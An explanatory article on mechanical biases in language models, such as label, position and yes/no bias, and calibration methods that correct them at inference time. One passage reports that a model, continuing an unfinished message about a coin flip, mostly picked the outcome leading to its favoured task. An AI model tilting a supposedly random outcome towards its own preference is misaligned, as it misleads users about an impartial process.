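# Mechanical bias in language models and how to reduce it at inference time

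## What a mechanical bias is, how it is detected and where it can be corrected

A mechanical bias is a systematic tilt in a language model's output that comes from a feature of the input or output irrelevant to the task. The feature may be the letter beside an answer option, the place of a document in a long prompt, the length of a reply, or how common a word is. The term is not settled. Researchers who study particular cases refer to label bias, selection bias, position bias, response bias or the influence of the prior, and their measures overlap.

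### From scores to words

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose a model has only three tokens, and after some question their logits are 2 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 0 for "Maybe". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. In the last step, sampling, the software that runs the model either always takes the most likely token, here "Yes", or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case it picks "No" about one time in four. A temperature setting divides all the logits by a constant before the softmax. At a temperature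 of 0.5, the probability of "Yes" rises to 87%.

If 1.5 is added to the logit of "No" after every question, whatever the question asks, the probabilities become 36% for "Yes", 59% for "No" and 5% for "Maybe", making "No" the most likely answer. This is the simplest form of mechanical bias. Adding 1.5 to a token's logit multiplies its probability relative to the other tokens by e to the power 1.5, or about 4.5. If the constant can be estimated, it can be corrected by subtracting it from the logit or dividing the matching factor out of the probability. A model's prior is the probability it gives an answer before the content of the question has any effect, and dividing out the prior is called prior calibration.

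The logits depend on the model's weights, the internal numbers that developers adjust during training. In pre-training, they adjust the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The result is called a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as dialogues in which an assistant follows instructions. Preference training uses judgements about which of several replies is better, and adjusts the weights to make replies like the preferred ones more likely.

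Mechanical bias can come from the training text, where a frequent token may acquire a high probability that carries over into contexts that give no reason for it. It can also come from the architecture. MIT News describes research that traces position bias to masking, the number of attention layers and the way a model encodes position. Preference training adds the habits of its raters, and Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, describes this training as replacing one poorly understood set of biases with another, inferred from far fewer people. These sources interact. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found that models of different sizes trained on the same data did not share a consistent bias, which suggests that word frequency is not the whole explanation.

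### What sets it apart from other tilts and errors

Random error has no direction, so a model with two nearly equal candidates may switch between them when the options are reordered and still favour no position overall. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) separately measured how often answers changed and which way they leaned, on 41 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and 12 benchmarks. The share of questions on which the answer changed with the order fell as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95), and the changes were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. The direction in which the changing answers leaned, which is the only part that counts as bias here, followed the model's prior for particular option letters.

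A justified prior also favours one answer, but it improves accuracy. If nine in ten messages in an inbox are harmless, a filter that leans towards "harmless" on an ambiguous message will be right more often than one that does not. The same lean is a mechanical bias if it arises because "harmless" is a more common word than "spam", or if it persists on a batch in which half the messages are spam. Whether a prior is justified therefore depends on the true rate of each answer in the material being classified, which is a fact outside the model.

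Social stereotypes differ from mechanical biases in that they concern groups of people, and calling one harmful requires a judgement about which inferences are acceptable. Recognising that the third document in a prompt should count as much as the first requires no such judgement.

Mechanical bias is hardest to distinguish from the leanings of the assistant's character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. A character has leanings too, such as a cautious character's tendency to decline some requests, which depends on what the request means.

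Their example of a strange self-contradiction falls between the two. Asked "Is 3 + 5 = 8?", Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, but its visible reply opened with "No" and called the equation incorrect. It reversed itself in the next line, apologised, and ended by affirming that the equation is true. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards "No" on yes-or-no questions about basic arithmetic. That description makes the bias look mechanical, since the token "No" has a high score at the start of the reply and the calculation the model has just written does not outweigh it. Their best guess, however, is that the model represents the Assistant in two conflicting ways, as someone who answers "No" to simple sums, perhaps because they look like trick questions, and as someone helpful and knowledgeable. If so, the bias belongs to the character, and the model contradicts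 itself because it fails to portray that character consistently.

The transcript fits both accounts, but evidence from other models somewhat favours the mechanical one. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on yes-or-no questions, including 1,200 sums, and found a moderate lean towards "No" in every model. Six were base models, which have had no training as an assistant. An earlier paper, *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2025), tested 16 models for the human habit of saying "yes", which psychologists mostly explain by social pressure. Without examples in the prompt, all four model families leaned towards "yes" on one set of questions, and three of the four leaned towards "no" on another. A bias that came from an agreeable or suspicious character would probably keep a more consistent direction across question sets.

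The choice of a single word can instead reflect a character trait. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model favours and a harmful one. In one version, the model continued with the outcome that led to the favoured task 88% of the time and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, which also swapped heads and tails, the model leaned towards whichever outcome led to the favoured task, while the base model mostly stayed near even odds. A comparable check on the "3 + 5 = 8" case would be to run Haiku's base model on simple sums. If it already leaned towards "No", that lean would be hard to attribute to the Assistant.

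### Four tests

**Reorder or relabel the content.** In a permutation test the same content appears in a different order or under different labels, and the tester checks whether the answer changes. Ok and colleagues ask each question once per rotation of its options, so that every option stands once in every position. An answer that stays with one option then lands once on each position. An answer stuck on the first position names a different option each time, which counts as a flip. From this they derive an exact identity:

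spread of answers over positions = flip rate × positional skew

The spread is the standard deviation of the positions' shares of all answers. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes when the options are reordered, and the skew is the same standard deviation computed on those questions alone. With two options per question, a model that flips on 40% of questions and always picks the first position on those has a skew of 0.5 and a spread of 0.2. A second model that flips on 80% and picks the first position three quarters of the time on those has a skew of 0.25 and the same spread of 0.2. If the second model's flips were divided evenly between the positions, its spread would be zero, although 80% of its answers would still depend on the order.

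A model that gives the same wrong answer every time also passes a permutation test. Checking only the final answer misses changes in confidence, so *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) defines a score from the variance of each option's probability over all orderings. Testing every ordering of four options takes 24 runs, while testing only the rotations takes four. The consistency measure in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) uses all 24 orderings.

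Bias on yes-or-no questions can be detected by reversing a comparison, since there are no answer options to shuffle. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) used 4,834 pairs of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where the correct answer to exactly one question is "Yes". Each model answered every question ten times, giving its reasoning each time. A pair counted as a failure if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, if the model's answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned towards "Yes" or "No" by at least 5%, and if the correct answer to the less accurately answered question went against that lean. Failure rates ranged from 0.04% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, both since superseded. The base model Llama 3.1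 70B failed on 3.25% of pairs and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 2.09%, so assistant training cannot be the only cause.

The written reasoning showed little sign of the bias. When asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "No" in 198 of 200 runs and gave the hemispheres as its reason. When the places were swapped, it still answered "No" in 126 of 200 runs. In the example shown, its reason was that "south of" means little between continents. Each argument is plausible by itself. Arcuschin and colleagues allow for another explanation, that the changed wording leads the model to recall different facts, in which case reordering would not be a clean test.

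A tester can estimate a model's prior over the answers by replacing the question with an input that carries no evidence, such as "N/A", and reading off the probability of each answer. The test takes little compute and needs no answer key, but the prior on an empty input may differ from the prior on real questions. In a 2025 experiment, Bhatt and Ivanova measured the scores of "Yes" and "No" after only the start-of-text marker and subtracted them from the scores on each real question. On one question set, with two worked examples in the prompt, the average bias changed by −208%. A change of −100% would have removed the bias, so this overcorrected and left a bias of about the original size in the opposite direction. On their other set, the same procedure removed only 56% of the bias. When they instead subtracted mean scores taken from real questions of the same kind, the bias changed by between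 −91% and −106% in all four conditions.

**Comparing output frequencies with a known reference can reveal a response bias.** On a test where half the right answers are "Yes", a model without a response bias should answer "Yes" about half the time. A common measure of the difference is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's share of the model's outputs and its share of the key. Bhatt and Ivanova report a distance of 0.410 for Llama 3.1 8B on a balanced set of short reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers, which means the model gave one answer 91% of the time. That imbalance limits accuracy to 59%. The model scored 59.0%, so it was almost always right when it gave the other answer. Correcting for the bias raised its accuracy by 28.9 points.

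An unbiased model can also give uneven answers if the answer key is uneven. If 40% of the right answers are "C", a perfect model says "C" 40% of the time. Zheng and colleagues therefore grouped questions by their correct answer and compared accuracy between the groups, instead of counting the answers given. Balanced counts can also hide bias. A model that leans towards "Yes" on questions about animals and towards "No" on sums may say each half the time overall while making errors on both topics. Two biases can also work in opposite directions within a single question. When Zheng and colleagues removed the option letters, some Llama 2 models became slightly more biased, which suggests that a preference for certain letters had been masking a preference for certain positions.

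Reif and Schwartz (2024) point out in *Beyond Performance* that average probabilities can make a severe bias look mild. A mean of 55% for one answer and 45% for the other seems nearly balanced, but if the model assigns those probabilities on every question, it never gives the second answer. A bias in the average can also leave accuracy even across answers for now and cause errors once the questions get harder. They recommend reporting both the average probabilities and the accuracy for each class. Open-ended text, where the concern may be an overused word, has no answer key, so the tester must first choose a body of writing as the reference.

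Researchers can look for a bias as a direction in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, on activations from many prompts to predict which way the output will lean. Using such probes, Arcuschin and colleagues found that the biases in their comparison questions were partly encoded before the reasoning began. This timing supports the view that the reasoning served to justify an answer already favoured, though they do not claim to have settled the direction of causality.

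A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so researchers usually add or subtract the probe's direction as a steering vector while the model runs and check whether the behaviour changes. Failing to find a direction is weak evidence that the bias is absent, because the bias may have no simple direction. Marks and colleagues warn of a streetlight effect, in which researchers may mostly find features carried over from pre-training because these may be easier to interpret than features created by later training. A bias introduced by preference training could therefore be harder to detect.

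### Where a correction can act

An inference-time correction changes something while the model runs, without changing its weights. A data-level fix means changing or adding training examples and then training the model on them.

| Where it acts | What changes | Who can apply it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Instructions, worked examples, order of the content | Any user | Little, but the effect is uncertain |
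| Repeated prompts | Several orderings, then a vote or an average | Any user | One run per ordering |
| Attention and activations | Weight given to parts of the input; a steering vector; null-space projection, which removes the component along a direction | Whoever runs the model and can reach its internals | Finding the right place; possible side effects |
| Logits | Subtraction of an estimated prior, or a combination of two sets of logits | Whoever can read the token probabilities | A calibration set or a second query |
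| Sampling | Temperature, or limits on particular tokens | Whoever controls the sampling settings | Also affects uses of a token that were fine |
| Training data | Balanced or reordered examples, preference pairs | Whoever can train the weights | Data, a training run and fresh tests |

The prompt is the easiest place to intervene, but changing it often has little effect. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them without bias, the spread in its accuracy depending on which letter was correct rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Averaging over orderings reduces the bias more, because a preference tied to position then affects every option in turn, but it requires more computation as the number of options grows.

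Corrections at the logits take less computation. Bhatt and Ivanova's 2026 method averages the log-probability of each answer over about 100 calibration questions, balanced between the possible answers, and subtracts that average from the answer's score on every later question. Each later question needs no extra run of the model. *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks* (2024) instead queries the model with both the full prompt and a deliberately weakened version, and takes a weighted combination of the logits. The user has to choose the weakened prompt and the weight.

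These methods need numerical scores, which the providers of closed models may withhold. They also have to suit the model, prompt format and dataset. When Bhatt and Ivanova moved a correction to another model of the same family or to another prompt format, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about 10% of cases. Between datasets with the same type of question, it did so in 22% of cases. Anyone who rewrites a prompt will therefore probably need to calibrate the correction again.

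A data-level fix instead requires the developer to do the work once, and afterwards every user gets the changed model with no extra computation per query. Users of a closed model have to wait for the developer or rely on whatever fine-tuning service the company sells. The training can be small. For each task, Reif and Schwartz used LoRA to train a separate set of added weights on only 16 examples. On Llama 2 7B, this raised accuracy far more than calibration with content-free inputs did and made accuracy more even across the classes, though considerable differences remained. It also moved the average probabilities further from uniform, so one of their two measures of bias improved while the other got worse. The models are old, but the result is a reason to test a retrained model for bias directly rather than assume that better accuracy means the bias is gone.

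### Resnik's argument that bias comes with the design

Resnik, a computational linguist, argues that no correction of these kinds can solve the problem of harmful bias. A language model is by definition an approximation of the probability distribution of human text, and training makes that approximation closer. To approximate the text well, the model has to pick up much of what lies behind it, including stereotypes. The training objective doesn't distinguish between kinds of regularity, because they all appear in the text as patterns of co-occurrence. For example, a nurse is a healthcare worker by definition. A nurse also probably wears blue at work, which is only a fact about the present but is harmless to use. A nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, which may be just as true statistically, but it would be wrong to use this to guess which guest at a party is the nurse.

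He argues that preference training cannot sort them out afterwards, because its raters are few, their instructions are vague and norms change. The procedure also penalises the new model for moving far from the old one, so that it keeps the abilities it gained in pre-training. He compares the effort to squeezing a balloon, where pressing one place makes another bulge.

Most of this concerns social bias and depends on norms. The part that bears on mechanical bias is his opening definition, which is free of them. Let P(o) be the distribution of a system's outputs when one ignores the input, and P(o | a) the distribution given an input a. Resnik first defines bias as

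B = 1 / D(P(o | a) ‖ P(o))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. If the input makes no difference, D is zero and the bias is infinite. A constant pull towards "No" fits this well: the stronger the pull, the less the answer depends on the question.

Position bias fits it badly. A model that always recommends the first document in a list gives outputs that vary a great deal with the input, only they vary with the wrong part of it. His second formula comes closer. It compares the outputs with those that the system would give if its representation of the input left out whatever it ought not to use. He means information such as membership of a protected group; put "position in the list" in its place and the formula describes a mechanical bias. (As printed, it too takes the inverse of the divergence, which would make the bias largest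 when the forbidden information has no effect. The divergence itself seems to be what the argument needs.)

Two steps of the larger argument also apply to mechanical bias. Training on raw text rewards a model for reproducing frequencies whether or not they are relevant to a later task, and the penalty for straying from the pre-trained model helps to preserve them. The objection from vague and shifting norms does not apply, because anyone can state exactly what a model free of position bias would do and test for it. The case for inevitability is therefore weaker here. Bhatt and Ivanova brought the measured bias close to zero on several tasks, though their corrections seldom worked when the prompt changed, much as one would expect from the balloon comparison. Resnik also limits his claim to general-purpose models pre-trained on a huge and largely unselected sample of text, and grants that selected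 material might produce less bias, and a data-level fix is a small step in that direction.

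## Classification: a preference for certain label words

A language model can classify a text without extra training if the prompt ends where the label should go. The prompt usually starts with a few labeled examples, such as "Subpar acting" followed by "Negative" and "Beautiful film" followed by "Positive", and ends with an unlabeled review. The software then compares the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" as the next word and reports the more probable label.

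A model can give one label word a higher probability even when there is nothing to classify. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, with the two examples above followed by "N/A" in place of a review. GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, whereas an unbiased model would give it 50%.

A preference for certain label words can hide a model's ability to tell positive reviews from negative ones. With one prompt that Zhao and colleagues tested, GPT-3 gave "Positive" such high probabilities that it often mislabelled negative reviews. But it mostly gave "Positive" a lower probability for negative reviews than for positive ones, and raising the threshold from 50% to 68% would have separated them with 94% accuracy. The preference also changes with the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the order of two worked examples, the accuracy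 of the smallest GPT-3 model they tested fell from 88.5% to 51.3%, which is close to chance.

### What causes the lean

Zhao and colleagues named three causes. The first, majority label bias, is a tendency to predict the label that appears most often among the worked examples. It explains why adding one example can lower accuracy, since GPT-3 often repeated that example's label. On DBPedia, a set of texts on 14 topics, the small model's accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. The second, recency bias, is a tendency to predict the label nearest the end of the prompt. After three positive examples and then a negative one, the model answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time.

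Common token bias is a model's tendency to choose words that were frequent in its pre-training text. DBPedia has the same number of texts on each topic, but GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". How often the model chose a topic correlated moderately (r = 0.67) with the frequency of the topic's name on the web.

Tests on later models support these causes only in part. Reif and Schwartz varied the balance of labels among eight worked examples across 197 two-label tasks. Bias hardly rose until at least seven of the eight examples had the same label. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, kept the examples balanced and changed the label words. Among 14 strong leans where one label word was at least 2.5 times as frequent as the other, only seven favoured the more frequent word. The model's scores for the two words with no worked examples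 in the prompt predicted the direction of the lean better, matching it in 33 of 45 cases. Much of the lean therefore seems to be in the model before it reads any examples, but word frequency does not predict it.

### Contextual calibration

The correction that Zhao and colleagues proposed, contextual calibration, measures the prior on a content-free input and divides it out. Suppose the prompt with "N/A" gives 0.7 for "Positive" and 0.3 for "Negative", and the same prompt with a real review gives 0.6 and 0.4. Uncorrected, the review counts as positive. The correction has three steps:

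1. Divide each probability for the review by the matching probability for "N/A". This gives 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86 for "Positive" and 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33 for "Negative".
2. Add the two results, which gives 2.19.
3. Divide each result by the sum, so that the new probabilities add up to one. They are 0.39 for "Positive" and 0.61 for "Negative".

The answer changes to "Negative". The review was evidence against "Positive", since that label was less likely with the review than without one. With two labels, the division has the same effect as raising the threshold from 50% to 70%. This is the same fix as the 68% threshold above, but finding it requires no labelled reviews.

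In general form, the corrected probabilities are

q = softmax(Wp + b), with W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹ and b = 0

where p is the list of label probabilities for the real input and p_cf is the list for the content-free input. The matrix W divides each entry of p by its counterpart in p_cf. The softmax turns the example's results into 0.38 and 0.62 instead of 0.39 and 0.61, but it never changes which label comes out on top. Zhao and colleagues compare the procedure to zeroing a weighing scale before use. They distinguish it from calibration in the more common sense, which is about making a model's stated confidence match its accuracy.

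The gains were largest where GPT-3 had been doing badly. On AG News, which has four news topics, the largest model's accuracy with no worked examples rose from 43.9% to 73.9%. On film reviews with four examples, accuracy rose only from 93.6% to 94.3%. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with eight examples, it fell from 66.2% to 65.5%.

The choice of content-free input also affects accuracy. In one test on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without correction. Calibrating on the word "the" raised it to 69.1%, on "N/A" to 74.2%, and on a string of random letters to 79.3%. Zhao and colleagues average the probabilities from "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string, which gave 79.0%. PriDe, a method for multiple-choice questions, similarly removes a prior over option letters, and other researchers calibrate rankings.

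### Other reference inputs

Contextual calibration has worked much less well on later models. Reif and Schwartz tested it on 279 tasks with Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon models and found little or no gain in accuracy. In instruction-tuned models, it made the bias considerably worse. They suspect that these models were trained on carefully written inputs that rarely include a bare "N/A", so their output for it is a poor estimate of their prior on real text. Bhatt and Ivanova found that contextual calibration lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on four-choice questions by 9.5 to 14 percentage points.

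Domain-context calibration uses an input that looks more like the task. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, pool the words of the unlabelled texts that they want to classify and draw words at random until they have a string as long as an average text. They repeat this M times and average the results:

P̄(y | C) = (1/M) × Σ P(y | random text j, C)

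Here y is a label and C is the rest of the prompt. Random words from film reviews don't form a coherent statement about any film, but they reveal the label bias that the vocabulary alone triggers. In Reif and Schwartz's tests, which used 20 random texts per task, correcting for this bias helped considerably when the prompt had few or no worked examples, but mostly didn't help instruction-tuned models given eight or more.

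A related method starts from the observation that one meaning can have several wordings. If a model splits its probability between "sofa" and "couch", each may score lower than a worse answer that has no synonym. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, argue that the raw probability of an answer is for this reason a poor score. They propose pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much the question x raises the probability of the answer y:

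PMI(x, y) = log [P(y | x) / P(y)] = log [P(x | y) / P(x)]

The two forms are equal by Bayes' rule. P(x) is the same for every answer, so by the second form, the answer with the highest PMI is the one that would make the question most probable.

The probability of an answer without any context, P(y), is hard to estimate well because an answer phrase seldom opens a text. Holtzman and colleagues therefore replace P(y) with the probability of the answer after a short string typical of the task, usually the closing words of the prompt. Suppose a model gives "car" a probability of 0.10 and "tram" 0.04 after a question about city transport, but 0.02 and 0.001 after the closing words alone. The question has made "car" 5 times as likely and "tram" 40 times as likely, so the method chooses "tram". The arithmetic is the same as in contextual calibration, with the closing words in place of "N/A".

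### Priors estimated from real texts

In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) estimate the prior from the texts to be classified instead of from artificial inputs. They use the model's average score for each label over a batch of these texts. According to the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), they did this because earlier methods can misjudge the prior when the texts are several sentences long. Zhou and colleagues report better results than earlier calibration methods on more than ten language and image tasks, using Google's PaLM 2 models and the image model CLIP.

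The average over a batch is a fair estimate of the prior only if the labels are about equally common in the batch. Suppose an unbiased model classifies a batch in which nine out of ten reviews are positive, and its average probability for "Positive" is 0.86. For a mildly positive review, to which the model gives 0.8, the division yields 0.8 / 0.86 = 0.93 for "Positive" and 0.2 / 0.14 = 1.43 for "Negative". Normalizing these scores gives "Positive" a probability of 39%, so the method labels the review negative because it corrects for the real majority of positive reviews as if it were a bias.

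Bhatt and Ivanova's method, RBCorr, subtracts each answer's average score on a set of calibration questions. It avoids this problem because each answer is correct equally often in the set, but someone has to label the questions, which batch calibration does not require. Sets of up to 1,000 questions worked only slightly better than sets of 100. A balanced set gives the right correction only when the answers are equally common in the material being classified. If one answer is more common, the user has to factor in its true rate after removing the model's own prior.

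On yes-or-no questions, RBCorr and batch calibration raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by similar amounts, but RBCorr removed more bias. On reading comprehension, for example, RBCorr added 28.9 points, batch calibration 26.5 and contextual calibration 11.8. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the labels were the digits 0, 1 and 2. Contextual calibration added 11.7 points and RBCorr only 5.4, but contextual calibration barely reduced the bias (total variation distance fell from 0.333 to 0.304), while RBCorr cut it to 0.111. Choosing between these two by accuracy alone would have favored the method that left most of the bias in place. All the test sets were balanced, so the comparison does not show how well batch calibration works on an unbalanced batch.

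Reif and Schwartz estimated the prior from real texts without needing new labels, by using the worked examples already in the prompt. Their leave-one-out calibration removes one example at a time and has the model classify its text using the others, so that the model cannot copy the answer. It averages the probabilities within each label and then across labels, so that an unbalanced set of examples does not distort the prior. With 8 or 16 examples, this beat contextual and domain-context calibration by a wide margin on accuracy and both measures of bias, and it also worked on instruction-tuned models.

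### Labels of several tokens

Most of these methods assume that each label is a single token, but many labels have several. A program that reads only the first token cannot distinguish "very positive" from "very negative". The probability of a whole label is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so each further token lowers it. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) shows that Llama 3.1 8B over-predicted short topic labels such as "Sports" and "Health" as a result.

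The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, but this favors labels whose later tokens are easy to guess from the earlier ones. Suppose "Sports" has a probability of 0.3, while the three tokens of "Business & Finance" have probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95. The product for the longer label is 0.17, which ranks it below "Sports", but its geometric mean is 0.56, which ranks it above, mainly because its last two tokens are so predictable.

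Normalized contextual calibration (NCC) also divides each label's geometric mean by the geometric mean that label gets on content-free inputs. If those inputs give "Business & Finance" 0.5 and "Sports" 0.2, the final scores are 1.11 and 1.5, so "Sports" again has the higher score. The predictable ending of "Business & Finance" raises its score with or without a real text, so the division cancels the effect.

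Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compared the methods on eight datasets with five worked examples per prompt. They measured macro-F1, the average across classes of a score that combines precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. NCC beat the next-best method by 6.9 to 8.8 points, depending on the model. On Banking77, a set of banking requests with labels such as "card delivery estimate", Llama 3.1 8B scored 37.8 without correction and 59.5 with NCC.

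Contextual calibration, extended to whole labels but without the geometric mean, scored 0.1 on the same data. Long labels have tiny probabilities on a content-free input, and dividing by those probabilities raised their scores so much that the model almost always chose long labels. NCC also lowered some scores. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 83.8 to 78.0 on AG News and from 42.3 to 38.2 on a film-review set with five grades. Both tasks have few, simple labels, and the five worked examples already covered nearly all of them, so there was probably little bias left to remove.

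### Label collapse in diffusion models

Guo and Yuan studied what they call label collapse, the extreme case in which a model gives every text the same label. Three of their five models were diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several passes. The other two, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, write from left to right. Each test used 200 texts, 100 for each label.

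All five models collapsed on some pairs of label words. With eight worked examples in alternating order, four of the five answered "positive" for 88% to 91% of film reviews. When Guo and Yuan kept the same reviews and examples but renamed the labels "strong" and "weak", all five divided their answers roughly evenly. Four models collapsed on "kind" and "cruel", and all five collapsed on "circle" and "square", in 170 of 172 conditions with at least four examples. Changing the label words may thus be the easiest correction available, but finding out which words avoid a collapse requires testing each model.

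Accuracy alone does not reveal a collapse, because a model that always gives the same label scores 50% on balanced data, as does one that guesses. Guo and Yuan therefore compute the log-odds for each text, which is the logit of one label word minus the logit of the other. If the log-odds are far from zero on the same side for all texts, the model has collapsed. All the calibration methods subtract an offset from the log-odds and differ only in where they get that offset. The table shows how many of 45 collapsed cases, across all five models, each method brought back to a roughly even split.

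| Method | Source of the prior | Cases rebalanced, of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string | 16 |
| Domain-context calibration | Random words from the task's texts | 16 |
| A variant of PMI | The same text, without worked examples | 4 |
| Batch calibration | Average over the test batch | 45 |

The 45 out of 45 for batch calibration overstates how well the method works. Subtracting the average centres the scores on zero, so if they are spread symmetrically, half fall on each side whether or not they carry any information. Accuracy is a better measure, and it recovered in 36 of the 45 cases. In the other nine, the centred scores carried no information about the text. The batches were also exactly balanced, the condition that suits the method best. Guo and Yuan regard batch calibration as a way to locate the bias rather than a fix for deployment,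 because it needs the whole test batch.

Contextual calibration failed mostly because the lean on "N/A" was smaller than the lean on real texts. If the log-odds are 2 on "N/A" and average 5 on real texts, subtracting 2 still leaves nearly every text with the same label. Among the 38 worst cases, the method repaired four of the five in which the lean on content-free inputs was at least 80% of the full lean, but none of the 18 in which it was less than 55%. The correction could also stop working as the prompt grew. With up to 16 worked examples, the corrected answers of LLaDA, a diffusion model, were split almost evenly between the labels, but with 24 it answered "positive" every time.

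The gap between batch calibration and contextual calibration widened with four labels. Guo and Yuan ran a larger test on AG News, using seven models and 12 sets of label words, and found 894 collapsed cases. Batch calibration repaired 824 of them and contextual calibration repaired 49. They also tried whole-label scoring with length normalisation, the first step of NCC, on 15 collapsed cases with two labels, and it repaired none. Label length was probably not the cause of those 15 collapses, since new word pairs with equal token counts also collapsed.

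These results concern scores read from a single pass. A diffusion model produces its final answer only after several passes, so Guo and Yuan also added the contextual correction to the label logits before each round of filling in. This repaired 4 of 96 conditions, though some of the 96 had nothing to repair. It worked for LLaDA on film reviews, where the share of "positive" fell from 88.5% to 51%. The share of "circle" stayed at 99% or more. In one nearly balanced condition, the correction lowered the share of "safe" from 59.5% to 22.5%. In another, the share of answers that were neither label rose from 1% to 23%.

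One case suggests that repeated passes can create a bias. On questions with the labels "true" and "false", the chat-tuned version of LLaDA got 65% to 94% right in a single pass, yet its finished answers were "true" 69% to 99% of the time. A prior measured in a single pass cannot correct a bias that appears only later. The effect seems rare, but it did appear in one of 2,901 conditions in the test with four labels.

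### A lean that depends on the text

Prior calibration assumes that a model's preference for a label is roughly constant from one text to the next. This may not hold for the task in *TriCalRAG* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026), where models labelled short extracts from computer logs as normal or anomalous, with equal numbers of each. The paper calls a result degenerate if the model labelled fewer than 15% or more than 85% of the extracts anomalous. The usual F1 score can hide this, because a model that always answers "anomaly" on balanced data scores 0.67.

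Of 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, 11 were degenerate without correction, 10 with contextual calibration and 12 with batch calibration. Adding the three most similar past extracts and their correct labels to the prompt worked far better. None of the eight combinations with these examples was degenerate without correction, though contextual calibration made two of them degenerate.

Single runs with two other models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5, hint at the reason. Without retrieved examples, both over-reported anomalies on the same two datasets and under-reported them on OpenStack, a set of cloud-computing logs. Both also missed many anomalies on HDFS, logs from a distributed file system. A fixed preference for one label word would skew the results in the same direction on every dataset. It seems more likely that the models did not know what a normal log looks like in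 each system, which is not a mechanical bias. With retrieved examples, Haiku called 57% of supercomputer log extracts anomalous, down from 92%, and its F1 score rose from 0.70 to 0.94. Patel and colleagues kept each extract out of its own search results but did not rule out near-duplicates, so some of the gain may come from copying a near-duplicate's label. The longer prompts also raised Haiku's cost from $0.94 to $2.15 per 1,000 extracts.

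### Calibration compared with retraining

Reif and Schwartz provide the most direct comparison of fine-tuning and calibration. Their training on 16 examples per task, described in the previous section, raised accuracy but left some bias. Their leave-one-out calibration came close to the retrained models' accuracy when the prompt held 8 or 16 examples, left less bias on both measures, and took much less computation. Fine-tuning on a few examples rewards the right answer on those examples but does not require the model's average output to be even across labels.

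General instruction tuning is a less direct data-level fix, because it is meant to make a model follow instructions and any effect on label bias is incidental. Bhatt and Ivanova's results allow a comparison with RBCorr for one pair of models, Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version. In the table, RBCorr corrects only the base model. Bias is the total variation distance from an even split, so lower is better.

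| Questions | Base model with RBCorr | Tuned model, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Sums | 86.6% right, bias 0.009 | 78.8% right, bias 0.159 |
| Reading comprehension | 87.9%, 0.009 | 86.6%, 0.131 |
| Properties of objects and animals | 87.0%, 0.011 | 86.3%, 0.036 |
| Everyday situations | 72.5%, 0.018 | 75.0%, 0.122 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 54.4%, 0.111 | 53.4%, 0.305 |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 59.1%, 0.117 | 59.7%, 0.221 |

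The corrected base model was less biased on all six sets and more accurate on four. Correcting the tuned model as well gave the highest accuracy on four of the six sets, so the two approaches can be combined.

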